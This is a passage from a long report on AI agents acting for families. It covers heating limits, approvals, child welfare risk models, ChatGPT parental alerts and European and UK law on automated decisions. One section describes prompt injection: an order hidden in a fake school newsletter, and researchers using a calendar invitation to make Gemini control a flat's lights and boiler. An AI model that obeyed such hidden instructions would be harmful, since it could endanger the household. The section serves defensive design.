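A study of a simulated family wellness assistant called "Nova" came closer to everyday use. In *From Chaos to Innovation*, Johnson, Becker and colleagues (2026) had three researchers play Nova in a group chat. One put the family's question to ChatGPT or Gemini, the second edited the answer, and the third adapted it to the family and posted it as Nova, usually within about a minute. Nine of the ten recruited families completed the four-week study.

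The chats soon became hard to follow. Parents typed at the same time, answered questions out of order and returned to old subjects. Within twenty minutes, one couple covered house-hunting, holiday activities and potty training. If the agent asks for approval to change the heating while the parents are discussing a hotel, a "yes" could answer either question. An approval button that repeats the room and the temperature would make clear what the parent was approving.

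Nova could also transfer families to a person. Eight of the nine families never asked for this unprompted, but families accepted seven of Nova's nine offers. If an agent involves a person only when a worried parent asks, help may therefore come too late. Families found Nova useful for drawing up a shortlist but wanted a person's help with the decision.

The study has clear limits. Three people filtered everything the language models wrote, so the families saw few of the errors that a real agent would make. All the families had incomes above $125,000. The research team was developing a product and applied for patents on ideas from the research. Every household had a child aged six to ten, but only the parents took part in the chats.

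### How warm does a home need to be?

The World Health Organization's 2018 housing guidelines give 18°C as a safe indoor temperature for most people in cold weather, and add that children, older people and those with chronic illnesses may need more. Britain's National Health Service recommends a room between 16 and 20°C for a sleeping baby, because overheating increases the risk of sudden infant death syndrome. The American Academy of Pediatrics also warns against overheating but sets no exact room temperature.

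This advice is hard to reduce to a single temperature. A room at 16°C may suit a baby in a warm sleeping bag but is too cold for a grandfather with heart disease. If they share the room, a range of 18 to 20°C roughly satisfies both recommendations. Treating warmer as always safer could put the baby at risk, so an agent needs an upper temperature limit as well as a lower one.

The thermostats in the overheated Colorado and Texas homes worked as designed, but thermostats can also fail. In January 2016, Nick Bilton of the *New York Times* described how a software fault had drained the battery of his Nest thermostat overnight. His baby's crying woke him at four in the morning, and the nursery was at 64°F (18°C), although he had set the thermostat to 70°F (21°C). That is still within the British range, but the heating was off, and the room would have got colder if everyone had slept until eight.

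A working thermostat can measure the wrong place. It may read 19°C in a warm hallway while a nursery with two outside walls is at 15°C. Moving the sensor into the nursery helps, as long as it isn't above the radiator.

The system may also be wrong about who is at home. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) uses a language model to imitate the people in a smart home, to look for safety faults without endangering anyone. One of the paper's rules requires the temperature to stay within a preset range while people are at home or asleep. This sensible rule doesn't cover the system's third mode, "away". A system that tracks phones could switch to "away" and let the house get cold while a grandmother without a phone is minding the baby.

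### A colder night to save money

In an invented example of how limits could work, a couple with a seven-month-old baby keep their flat at 19°C overnight. Their agent detects a high energy bill and proposes lowering the temperature to 15°C between 11pm and 6am. It is 3°C outside, and heating the flat for those seven hours costs £1.60.

A home loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, so the most the family could save is:

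saving = cost of the night × degrees lowered ÷ (usual indoor temperature − outdoor temperature)

Lowering the temperature by 4°C would save at most £1.60 × 4 ÷ 16, or 40p. The real saving would be smaller, because the flat takes hours to cool and loses extra heat in the meantime.

The sensor in the baby's room can be wrong by one degree, so the parents have set limits of 17 to 19°C instead of the recommended 16 to 20°C.

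| Overnight setting | Who decides | Most it could save per night |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 19°C | The agent, freely | 10p |
| 17°C up to 18°C | A parent, each time | 20p |
| Below 17°C | Nobody through the agent; a parent can do it by hand | 40p at 15°C |
| Above 19°C | Nobody through the agent; a parent can do it by hand | Nothing |

The agent may lower the setting to 18°C on its own. It can ask for 17°C, and its request should state the room, the temperature, the hours and the saving, so that a tired parent can see what the family would give up to save 20p. It may not lower the setting to 15°C at all. Ruling that out costs the family at most another 20p a night, which is worth paying to avoid having to trust the agent's judgement. For a family that badly needs the 20p, help such as Scotland's heating payment will do more than a better heating schedule.

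If neither parent answers by 11pm, the agent keeps the room at 18°C or above. The default has to be a temperature, because under a default of "leave everything as it is", heating that was off when the agent asked would stay off all night.

The minimum temperature has to be outside the agent's control. A thermostat or separate heating controller should enforce it, even when the internet is down or the system has marked the home as empty. The agent should have no tool for changing the minimum, switching to a different sensor or turning the controller off. Many thermostats have a built-in minimum, but it is often only a few degrees above freezing, to protect the pipes, so a parent should check the setting before relying on it.

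The controller also needs a plan for a faulty sensor. A missing reading is easy to detect, but a reading stuck at 18°C looks normal all night. The controller could compare it with a second sensor and treat a reading that never changes as a fault. If the two sensors disagree, it should alert an adult, since it can't determine whether the room is too cold or too hot. It should also alert an adult if the boiler breaks down, because changing the settings won't restore the heat.

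A parent may still choose 16°C by hand, because someone in the room can feel whether the baby's chest is warm and put her in a thicker sleeping bag, while the agent has only a temperature reading.

### Bedtimes, meals, medicine, school and doors

The same four questions apply to other routines. The table gives one cautious set of answers, which a family would have to adapt to its members.

| Routine | The agent may do | An adult must agree to | The agent has no power to | If nobody answers |
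|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime | Dim the lights, give a reminder | A new bedtime | Cut off a child's way of calling for help | The usual bedtime stands |
| Meals | Suggest recipes within the recorded diet | Orders that cost money | Change an allergy record | The stricter diet stands |
| Medicine | Remind people at the agreed time | A new reminder time | Change a dose or advise repeating one | A second adult gets an alert |
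| School messages | Summarise and draft | Every message it sends | Name a new person to collect the child | Nothing goes out, and an adult gets a call if it is urgent |
| Door locks | Report that a door is open | Locking a door remotely | Unlock a door or prevent exit from inside | The door stays as it is, and an adult gets an alert |

Medicine is the hardest of these because the agent can't tell a missed dose from an unrecorded one. If a father gives the evening dose but forgets to tick the box, a second reminder could lead the mother to give it again. But if he forgot the dose, the child goes without it unless the agent sends another reminder. The second message should therefore ask whether anyone gave the dose instead of telling someone to give it. Even that may not work. Many of the Nova families said digital nudges were too easy to ignore, and half volunteered that contact with a person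 made them feel more accountable. For a medicine that matters, a call from a relative may work better than a third notification.

Doing nothing about a school message is usually safe; a late reply about a cake sale, for example, hardly matters. But if the school writes that a child is ill and needs collecting, a draft reply that no parent has approved leaves her waiting in the office, so the agent should ring both parents. It shouldn't arrange for a neighbour to collect her, because the school would be releasing a child based only on a message from software.

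An agent needs rules for both unlocking and locking doors. Unlocking a door may let a stranger in, so Google's restriction makes sense. A parent might want the agent to lock the door at night to stop a toddler, or a grandmother with dementia, from wandering out, but this could trap someone, and the door still has to open from the inside in a fire. An alert when someone opens the door lets a nearby carer follow them without locking anyone in.

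People who see forty approval requests a day will stop reading them. That is a good reason to let the agent act without asking where mistakes do little harm, such as with lighting and shopping lists, and to have it ask only about the few decisions that need an adult.

### Instructions hidden in messages

An agent's language model receives its owner's request and the contents of her inbox as text, and may confuse the two. Someone can exploit this by hiding an order in an email or calendar invitation, which is called prompt injection. For example, a message that looks like a school newsletter might include a line telling the agent to turn off the heating and delete the message. If a mother asks the agent to summarise her emails, it may follow the newsletter's instruction as if it were hers.

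In 2025, the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions in a Google Calendar invitation and got Gemini to operate the lights, shutters and boiler in a flat. They reported the attack to Google, which introduced new protections.

Sounds and images can mislead a home agent, just as text can. *PromptShield Home* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell a real request from everything else it sees and hears, using 19 scenes that researchers acted out in a home with a smart speaker, cameras, lights and a television. In seven scenes, somebody speaks but isn't addressing the agent, which should do nothing. Others come in pairs, such as a real fall and a yoga pose, or an empty room and an occupied one. Because the scenes are few and scripted, a good score would be weak evidence that an agent is safe in a noisy family kitchen.

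Better detection will help, but some hidden instructions will probably get through. The limits in the heating case don't depend on detecting them. Even an agent completely fooled by a false newsletter can't set the nursery below 17°C, because it has no tool for doing so. It could set 18°C, but that would do no harm. An approval request gives less protection, since the newsletter could also contain a persuasive reason for 17°C. The software should therefore build the request from the action itself, showing the room and the temperature, and keep the model's explanation separate.

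### When two adults disagree

Suppose a mother sets the nursery to 19°C at ten, and at midnight the father tells the agent to make it 17°C. An ordinary thermostat uses the most recent setting, which is at least easy to understand. An agent could instead try to work out which parent has the better case, as the Plural Voices Model does, but then software would be settling an argument between parents.

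*PromptShield Home* has a simpler answer in its one scene with conflicting occupants, where the agent should ask or block the action. Here that would mean keeping the room at 19°C, telling both parents about the disagreement and waiting. Both temperatures are within the safe limits, so the baby is fine either way and the parents can settle it in the morning. If either parent asks for a setting outside the limits, the agent refuses, and that parent has to change it by hand.

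The rule "keep the safer setting" fails when two dependants need different temperatures. If a grandmother feels cold and a baby is too hot in the same room, no single setting is safer for both. Heating each room separately would solve this more reliably than any negotiation by the agent.

Disagreements over heating are more serious when a partner who has moved out still has the account and can turn the heating down remotely. The order would appear valid to the agent because it came from an authorised adult. The person who lives there needs to be able to remove that access at once, and to control the heating at the thermostat in the meantime. Android Authority reported a small step towards this in May 2026, when Google let Nest Thermostat owners use the device itself to pause automatic adjustments for outdoor temperature. A babysitter without an account can also use a control on the wall.

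## Who may approve, and what becomes of the dependant's privacy and wishes?

Designers of family software usually assume that a guardian's approval makes a decision acceptable. This is reasonable for a dentist's appointment or a new bedtime, because the parent knows the child and has the legal authority to decide. It is less reasonable when the guardian is under investigation or bought the software to watch the child, and it hardly works when several people each hold part of a guardian's authority.

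### When there is no single guardian to ask

When one parent cannot decide because they are under investigation, the other may be no better placed to do so. *Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports* (Max, 2026) describes the case of Katie Valdez, who told her younger children's father to leave their New York home in 2022 and obtained an order of protection against him. She says caseworkers from ACS, the city's child welfare agency, visited repeatedly for more than a year, sometimes in the middle of the night, questioning the children and searching their bodies for signs of abuse. In 2025 the father pleaded guilty to filing false reports.

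Valdez is suing the city and says caseworkers knew the allegations were false. ACS replies that state law requires it to assess a child's home after every report, even one that may be malicious. A rule that treated any parent's word as authoritative would have given the father as much power over the children as Valdez had.

At home, the parent who supervises the software is often also its customer. A father can buy an agent, tell it to report his 15-year-old daughter's location every hour, and then approve his own instruction. The company has a commercial reason to please him, and nobody independent checks whether the tracking is good for her. The families Wen and colleagues interviewed disagreed about this kind of question.

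Foster care divides authority further. In England, a care order gives the council parental responsibility, which it shares with the parents, while the foster carer makes only the decisions that the council delegates. American rules vary, but parents often keep some rights, such as a say in major medical treatment, unless a court ends them. If a girl in foster care uses an insulin pump, the carer enters her meals, a clinician chooses the settings, and the agency, a parent or a judge may have to consent to a new device. An app with only a single "parent" role cannot record who may make each of these decisions.

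### What the child is entitled to

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children, including those of courts, public agencies and private welfare bodies (Article 3). Article 12 gives a child who can form a view the right to express it in all matters affecting her, and adults must give it due weight according to her age and maturity. She must also have the chance to be heard in court and administrative proceedings, directly or through a representative.

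A child has a right to be heard, but a judge can listen carefully and still refuse what she wants, as when a ten-year-old asks to go home to a father who beats her. Adults who are sure they know what is best for a child can easily skip listening to her. In 2009, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child said that adults should prepare the child, hear her in a suitable setting, assess how well she understands the matter, tell her how much weight they gave her view, and offer her a way to complain.

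Allegheny's and New York's risk models calculate a score from administrative records without anyone asking the child anything. That is tolerable when the score only decides which file a supervisor opens, but a decision about where the child will live should take account of the child's wishes. If Indiana's matching algorithm ranks three foster homes for a 12-year-old, her caseworker could ask what matters to her before opening the ranking. She may care most about staying at her school or living with her brother. The record should keep her own words, since an AI-drafted summary may soften them.

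Children's ability to consent also develops gradually. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, Britain's highest court decided that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough. The test applies to each decision separately. A 13-year-old may understand what happens if she switches her insulin pump to manual mode for a football match, but not what would happen if she stopped taking insulin for a week. English courts can still overrule a young person who refuses life-saving treatment.

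Software normally goes by a child's birthday rather than her understanding, because a date is far easier to check. Parents could instead add each permission when she seems ready for it, such as control of the lights in her room at seven, her own reminders at ten and most of her privacy settings at fourteen.

In *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, Zhao argues that designers rely too heavily on protecting children. AI systems often treat children as passive subjects with little power to understand or contest what others decide about them. Zhao warns that adults who assume children can decide very little may stop them from learning to make decisions, but that assuming full capacity ignores how vulnerable they are.

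Part of Zhao's answer is "proxy agency", in which someone relies on a person with more power or expertise to act for them. For young children, this is the realistic form of agency. A six-year-old cannot challenge a sentence in her file, but an independent advocate who knows her could. Zhao argues the case without testing whether children with more say are safer or happier, so the paper supports giving children a voice more strongly than it supports any particular design.

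### Supporting an adult's choice

The law normally presumes that adults, including disabled and older people, can decide for themselves. Under supported decision-making, a person gets help to understand, weigh and communicate a choice, but still makes the decision. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to provide this support. In 2015, Texas became the first American state to pass a law recognising formal supported decision-making agreements.

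Suppose a woman of 80 with early dementia sometimes leaves the cooker on. Her daughter wants a kitchen camera and an AI agent that can cut the power. If the daughter decides alone, she replaces her mother's choice with her own. To support her mother in deciding, she would show her what the camera sees, explain who could watch, and describe alternatives such as a cooker that turns itself off after 20 minutes. If the mother then accepts that cooker and refuses the camera, her daughter may think this unwise, but under England's Mental Capacity Act an unwise decision does not by itself prove that someone is unable to decide.

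The daughter could still install the camera if she holds the administrator's password, and her mother might never notice. The mother should therefore own the account, with her daughter as a helper whose access she can remove. Support can also turn into pressure. If the daughter asks about the camera every evening for a month, her mother will probably agree, which is a good reason to involve someone else in the larger decisions.

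When someone cannot make a particular decision even with good support, English law requires others to act in her best interests, taking account of her wishes. The UN disability committee prefers a decision based on the best interpretation of what she would want. An AI model might help by finding patterns in her earlier choices, but its answer would be a guess and no substitute for asking her while she can still reply.

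### How asking for help becomes a risk factor

People who approve decisions about a family often rely on records made when the family sought help. Allegheny's screening tool, for instance, draws on linked records that include behavioural health data. Georgetown Law objects that such tools use information from supportive services, such as medical care and public benefits, to find families to investigate. A mother who tells a clinic that she is depressed may not expect her answer to count against her three years later.

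The case for joining records is strongest when each service knows only part of what is happening. Fast Lappalainen's *Protecting Children from Maltreatment with the Help of Artificial Intelligence* begins with a 40-year-old man found in a filthy flat near Stockholm in 2020, malnourished and without teeth. His mother had reportedly isolated him since he stopped going to school at 12. The school kept him on its class lists and gave him incomplete grades, and his older sister told social services that he might be suffering maltreatment. A system that matched the absences with the sister's report might have drawn attention to him. But the school and the authorities each knew enough to ask questions and did not act, so they might also have ignored a warning from the system.

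New York links fewer records than Allegheny. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), all six of ACS's tools use only the agency's own administrative data, and five of them use past investigations and time spent in foster care. One agency's records can still include sensitive information. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* reports that ACS's early models included over 260 data points, some related to mental health. Defector reports that one factor in the severe-harm model is whether the parent was abused as a child. A mother whom ACS failed to protect from abuse as a child could therefore get a higher score because of that abuse.

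A past investigation can help a model predict serious harm to a child even if such harm will occur in few of the families who have been investigated. Suppose that serious harm will come to a child in 100 of 10,000 families, and that the agency has already investigated 40 of those 100 and 1,980 of the other 9,900. Families with a previous investigation then face about twice the average risk, so a model will use that information. But serious harm will occur in only 40 of these 2,020 families, or about 2%.

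False reports make this worse. The documents that The Markup obtained show that the New York model also used the number of calls about a child and their length in minutes, so a former partner who keeps making malicious calls could raise a family's score. ACS scores every child in an active investigation, so it presumably scored the Valdez children too.

### What New York discloses, and what families learn

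According to the 2026 disclosure, ACS has retrained the severe-harm model on closed investigations from 2012 to 2022, so The Markup's description of a model based on cases from 2013 and 2014 is out of date. New York City (2025) listed the tool as using identifying information, but it no longer collects any and uses only a case number. This should limit the damage from a leak, but it gives families no extra privacy from ACS, which can use the number to open the file.

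The disclosure gives each tool's purpose and the kinds of data it uses, but does not list the variables or mention telling families about their scores. The city also began asking agencies to list a website where the public could learn more about each tool, but none of the six ACS entries gives one. The Markup found that ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents against ACS, said that nothing in the evidence her office receives suggests that these tools were used.

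The city publishes a description of the algorithm every year, and ACS gave The Markup its internal audit after a public records request, so EFF, a digital rights group, goes too far in saying that the algorithm operates "in complete secrecy". But a mother could not learn from these documents whether her case went to specialist reviewers because of a score.

ACS sensibly hides the scores from investigators, as Allegheny does, and also from reviewers. Hiding the scores does not justify hiding the model's existence from parents. ACS could tell every family under investigation that a model ranks open cases, what records it uses and how to correct a mistake. Since every family would receive the same notice, it would not warn a dangerous parent that ACS had singled him out.

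According to VICE, when state auditors asked whether the public could complain about the algorithm, ACS said there would be "no basis for a complaint", since employees make the decisions. ACS also told the auditors that the model produced fewer false positives than experienced caseworkers and treated racial groups more equitably. ACS may be right, even though, according to its own internal audit, predictions of severe harm are more likely to be wrong than right. But even if the model selects cases better than caseworkers do, it can still select the wrong family, and that family needs a way to complain.

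Supporters of predictive models say existing rules already protect the records. The *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, an unsigned document on the website of North Carolina's legislature, says the models should follow existing confidentiality requirements for child welfare files, and that most use information agencies already hold. Some states deliberately leave out data from other services. These limits are sensible and work well to keep outsiders from seeing a file, but they do less to stop the agency itself from using an old record for a new purpose. The FAQ also recommends excluding geography, whereas The Markup reports that New York's model used a family's borough and community district.

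### Does fear keep families from asking for help?

The sociologist Kelley Fong interviewed 83 low-income mothers in Rhode Island for a 2019 article. They generally kept using doctors, schools and other services despite their fear of child protective services, but they hid hardships and details of their home life from staff who might report them. A mother may take her son to the clinic for his cough but not mention that the heating is off, so nobody helps her get it back on.

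Fong's interviews are good evidence that fear changes what parents disclose. But they concerned reports made by people, so they do not show how much a risk score or a linked database adds to that fear. A researcher could find out by measuring how often parents ask for help with depression or housing before and after a county links those records, and comparing the change with that in similar counties that did not link them.

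Critics with very different politics share this fear. Georgetown Law's reading list uses the term "family policing" and emphasises the harm to poor families and families of colour. In *When Algorithms Replace Parents*, Julie Barrett of Conservative Ladies of America says that Washington State treated her as a threat while her teenage daughters were in crisis. She argues that a predictive model would have counted their hospital visits, school reports and shelter stays as evidence against her.

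No model was involved in Barrett's case, and her essay gives only her side of it. Whether her prediction is right depends on a model's data. One that uses health or school records might well count a teenager's breakdown against a parent who was trying to get her treated, while New York's model would include the breakdown only if it reached ACS's files. Barrett also objects to laws that let minors enter a shelter without their parents' knowledge. That secrecy is frightening for a fit parent, but a teenager running from a violent home may need it, and a shelter worker who has just met the girl cannot be certain which case this is.

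Since February 2025, ACS has used a model to score children about 100 days after their families start prevention services, which include support meant to keep families together. The model estimates the likelihood of another confirmed investigation within two years, and managers use the scores to decide which planning meetings an ACS specialist attends. A family may benefit from the specialist's attention, and a separate model helps ACS decide which families to consider for 100 housing vouchers. But parents who knew their children would be scored for the likelihood of another investigation might hesitate to accept help. Hiding the scoring is a poor solution, because parents who learn about it from a news report will probably trust the agency even less.

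### When a chatbot alerts a parent

Parents can monitor a child too, and OpenAI publishes some of the rules for how this works in ChatGPT. A parent and a teenager link their accounts after one invites the other. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent can then manage certain settings but cannot read the conversations. The teenager can ask which controls apply to her account but cannot change the settings her parent manages.

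In the alert system described in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. In *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, Engadget's Moon (2026) reported that the company would also notify parents of teenagers who broke its rules on violence.

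Independent testers found that the alerts often did not arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October 2026, is based on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating without triggering an alert. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18, although some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay.

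Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. A detection rate can't be calculated from these figures without knowing how many of the 450 prompts deserved an alert. A reviewer might also have recognised that some conversations were tests. But parents would surely expect an alert after explicit talk of suicide, so they should not take the absence of alerts as a sign that their child is well. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which can't easily be dismissed as hostile, since it advised OpenAI on the controls in 2025 and one of its directors called them "a good starting point".

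Even with better detection, alerting a parent could harm a child when that parent is the danger. Suppose a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that she wants to die because her stepfather, whose account is linked to hers, hits her. OpenAI promises in *Parental controls in ChatGPT* that an alert will contain only the information needed to support the teenager. But the stepfather would learn from even a brief alert that she had been confiding in someone, and he might respond by taking her phone.

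In 2025, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. Its announcement does not explain what reviewers should do when they can reach a parent but should not contact them. The girl cannot add her mother to the alerts, because each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. If she unlinks the accounts, OpenAI notifies her stepfather.

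OpenAI could let each teenager name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when the accounts are linked. If the teenager described the parent as the threat, reviewers would contact the second adult instead. Reviewers could not verify the accusation from a chat, and a teenager might invent one after an argument, but a needless call to an aunt does little damage. Teenagers should also know in advance what triggers an alert. Some will stop confiding in the chatbot as a result, much as the mothers in Fong's study held things back, and that is a real loss for those who have nobody else to tell.

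### Settling a disagreement

People who share authority over a dependant should agree in advance who makes the final decision if they disagree. They also need a rule for what the software does while they are deciding, because software that follows the latest instruction will favour whoever can send one fastest. The table gives one possible arrangement, although local law or a court order may require a different one.

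| Disagreement | Who has the last word | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager objects to location tracking | The parent, after hearing her reasons; an outside professional if she fears the parent | Tracking does not start |
| Separated parents disagree about a new insulin pump | A court, with the clinician's advice and the child's view | The present treatment continues |
| A foster carer and a parent disagree about a chatbot account | The agency or court responsible for the child | The account stays closed |
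| A daughter wants a camera in her mother's kitchen | The mother, unless she cannot make this decision even with support | The camera stays off |
| A parent disputes a record used in a score | Someone outside the team that wrote it | Anyone who opens the record sees that the parent disputes it |

An urgent case is one in which waiting for the right person could do more harm than acting without them. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm that acting now would prevent, and *W* the harm done by acting if there is no danger. Acting at once does more good than harm, on average, if

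*p* > *W* ÷ (*H* + *W*)

Suppose that leaving a child in real danger overnight would do 50 units of harm. Calling her aunt needlessly would do 1 unit, so a 2% chance of danger is enough to justify the call. Removing the child needlessly would do 20 units, so removal requires about a 29% chance of danger. If a judge can hear the case within an hour, removing her before the hearing might prevent only 10 units of harm, and the required chance rises to 67%. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but the comparison shows why weak evidence may justify a phone call and not a removal. It also supports having a judge on duty at night.

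A risk score that estimates the chance of a child's removal from home within two years is almost no help in deciding whether the child is safe tonight. To judge that, the caseworker needs to see the child and speak to her alone.

Emergency powers also need checking afterwards. New York allows ACS to remove a child without a court order in an emergency, but the agency must then go to court promptly. *Lawsuit claims ACS emergency separations specifically target Black and Brown families* (Lau, 2026) reports on a class action, led by two Black mothers, alleging that ACS took their children illegally. The claims are unproven. The Markup cites a civil liberties report in which Black children made up 52% of those removed without a court order, in a city where about 23% of people are Black. This disparity is a strong reason for someone outside the agency to examine each removal quickly, although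 it does not show which removals were wrong.

The same approach suits smaller emergencies at home. If a grandmother with dementia leaves the house at 3am, her agent may share her location with the nearest carer, although she normally keeps it private. The agent should stop sharing it once she is safe, and in the morning someone should tell her what happened and ask whether she wants it to do the same next time.

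## What does the law require before software decides?

Many older legal protections apply whether or not software played a part, because they depend on what the family stands to lose. For example, when New York's ACS removes a child without a court order, it has to go before a judge even if no software was involved. Newer laws depend on the software itself, and often apply only if no person was properly involved or if the system's purpose is on an official list. Together, these laws can require an agency to involve a person, give notice, explain its reasons, allow a challenge and assess the system before using it. The number of duties that apply varies by country and by decision, and very few apply inside a family's home.

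### Human involvement under European data protection law

Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR*). A decision is solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. To use health data or other sensitive information in such a decision, the agency needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

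Article 22 does not mention children. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, states that such a measure "should not concern a child". Recitals help judges interpret a law but cannot create a prohibition on their own. European data protection authorities have advised that, as a rule, organisations should not use the article's exceptions to make such decisions about children, but they accept that an automated decision may sometimes be necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare. An automatic heating payment to a disabled child would be much easier to defend on this basis than an automatic refusal.

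An agency can usually avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it explained only its general method. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

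On 7 December 2023, the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling relied on the German court's description of lenders who refused almost everyone with a poor score, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law. Otherwise, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA had not refused the loan. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

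The ruling left the German court to decide whether the score had been decisive in this case and whether an exception applied, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains. It also leaves welfare agencies unsure how closely their staff can follow a score before the score itself counts as the decision. It clearly does if staff refuse almost everyone with a poor score, but the court did not set a percentage.

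### What Britain changed in 2026

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Previously, an organisation could make a solely automated decision with significant effects only if an exception applied. It can now make most such decisions if it provides safeguards. It must inform people about the decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and challenge the result.

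The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, uses free school meals as an example in *What if we want to profile children or make automated decisions about them?* A council uses an automated system to decide from household information whether a child qualifies. The decision has a legal effect because the law provides for the meals, so the council must provide all four safeguards if no official is meaningfully involved. A seven-year-old can hardly contest a refusal, so in practice the council has to make the safeguards work for a parent too.

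Health data still have stronger protection. If the council's system also used a child's medical records, the council would need either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law. The same condition probably applies even to automatic payments that help families, such as Scotland's heating payment, because a disability benefit award reveals something about a child's health.

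The new articles do not mention children either. The ICO used to advise organisations in its guidance to pay careful attention to the recital on children. It now advises them to avoid automated decisions about children wherever possible. An organisation that still makes such decisions should be able to show how its safeguards take account of children's needs. This is sensible advice, but it leaves the organisation to judge whether it can avoid these decisions.

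The Act requires a way for people to challenge automated decisions, so Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, an opinion piece from early 2025, went too far in warning that the bill would leave them without one. The article's concern about token human review is better founded. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a tool to help staff decide claims for a sickness benefit, and the department's own risk assessment acknowledged that staff might simply accept the tool's suggestion.

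Such token approval can leave a family worse off than a decision by software alone. A family has a right to human intervention if software alone refuses its claim, but if an official clicks "agree" after a few seconds, the agency may claim that a person decided and that this right does not apply. The ICO says involvement must be active and not "just a token gesture", but a family would need to know how the official worked to prove that the approval was token. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

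### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Most of the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for purposes listed in Annex III. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines state that adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk. An agency that avoids Article 22 by having an official approve each result can therefore still have duties under the Act.

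Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes in this category systems that only recommend a decision, and those that flag a claim for possible fraud before a caseworker takes over. It also gives the allocation of limited home care hours as an example, so a formula like the one in Arkansas would be covered if it met the act's definition of AI. It is uncertain whether it would, because the act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

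Transcription tools can be exempt from most of these duties. For example, the Commission treats summarising a conversation with someone applying for benefits as a narrow procedural task if the caseworker was present and can check the summary. Relying on that check seems optimistic, because omissions are hard to catch.

Annex III does not clearly cover child protection, and the Commission's examples do not include a model that decides which families to investigate. The annex does cover systems that rank emergency calls and systems that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. A model that allocates family support might count as deciding access to a public service. But a score that a welfare agency uses only to decide whether to investigate a report of neglect probably falls outside all of these categories.

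AEQUITAS, a European project on fairness in AI, reached a similar conclusion about its own tool for flagging children at risk. Its *Introduction and background* argues that the tool does not directly affect people in the areas the act lists, and that any negative outcome for parents is likely to be justified if the flagging is accurate and used responsibly. This argument depends on the tool being accurate, which an assessment is supposed to test.

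The Commission can add new uses within the eight existing areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Many member states saw no need for changes yet, mainly because the rules had not started to apply, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026). The Commission does not have to review the areas themselves until August 2028.

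Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a covered system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Caseworkers who did not know which records a model used, like some in Douglas County, would not meet this standard. But the act does not set a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

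Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. A city that introduces a benefits model in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years without these safeguards. The postponement does not affect the GDPR.

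### American guidance and state laws

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. The closest thing in child welfare is the Administration for Children and Families' advice to keep a "human in the loop", which appears in the Child Welfare Information Gateway's *AI in Child Welfare* (2026). The article presents AI as support for professional judgement, not a replacement for it. This guidance sets no approval procedure, deadline or penalty, and it does not by itself make it illegal for a county to let software screen reports alone.

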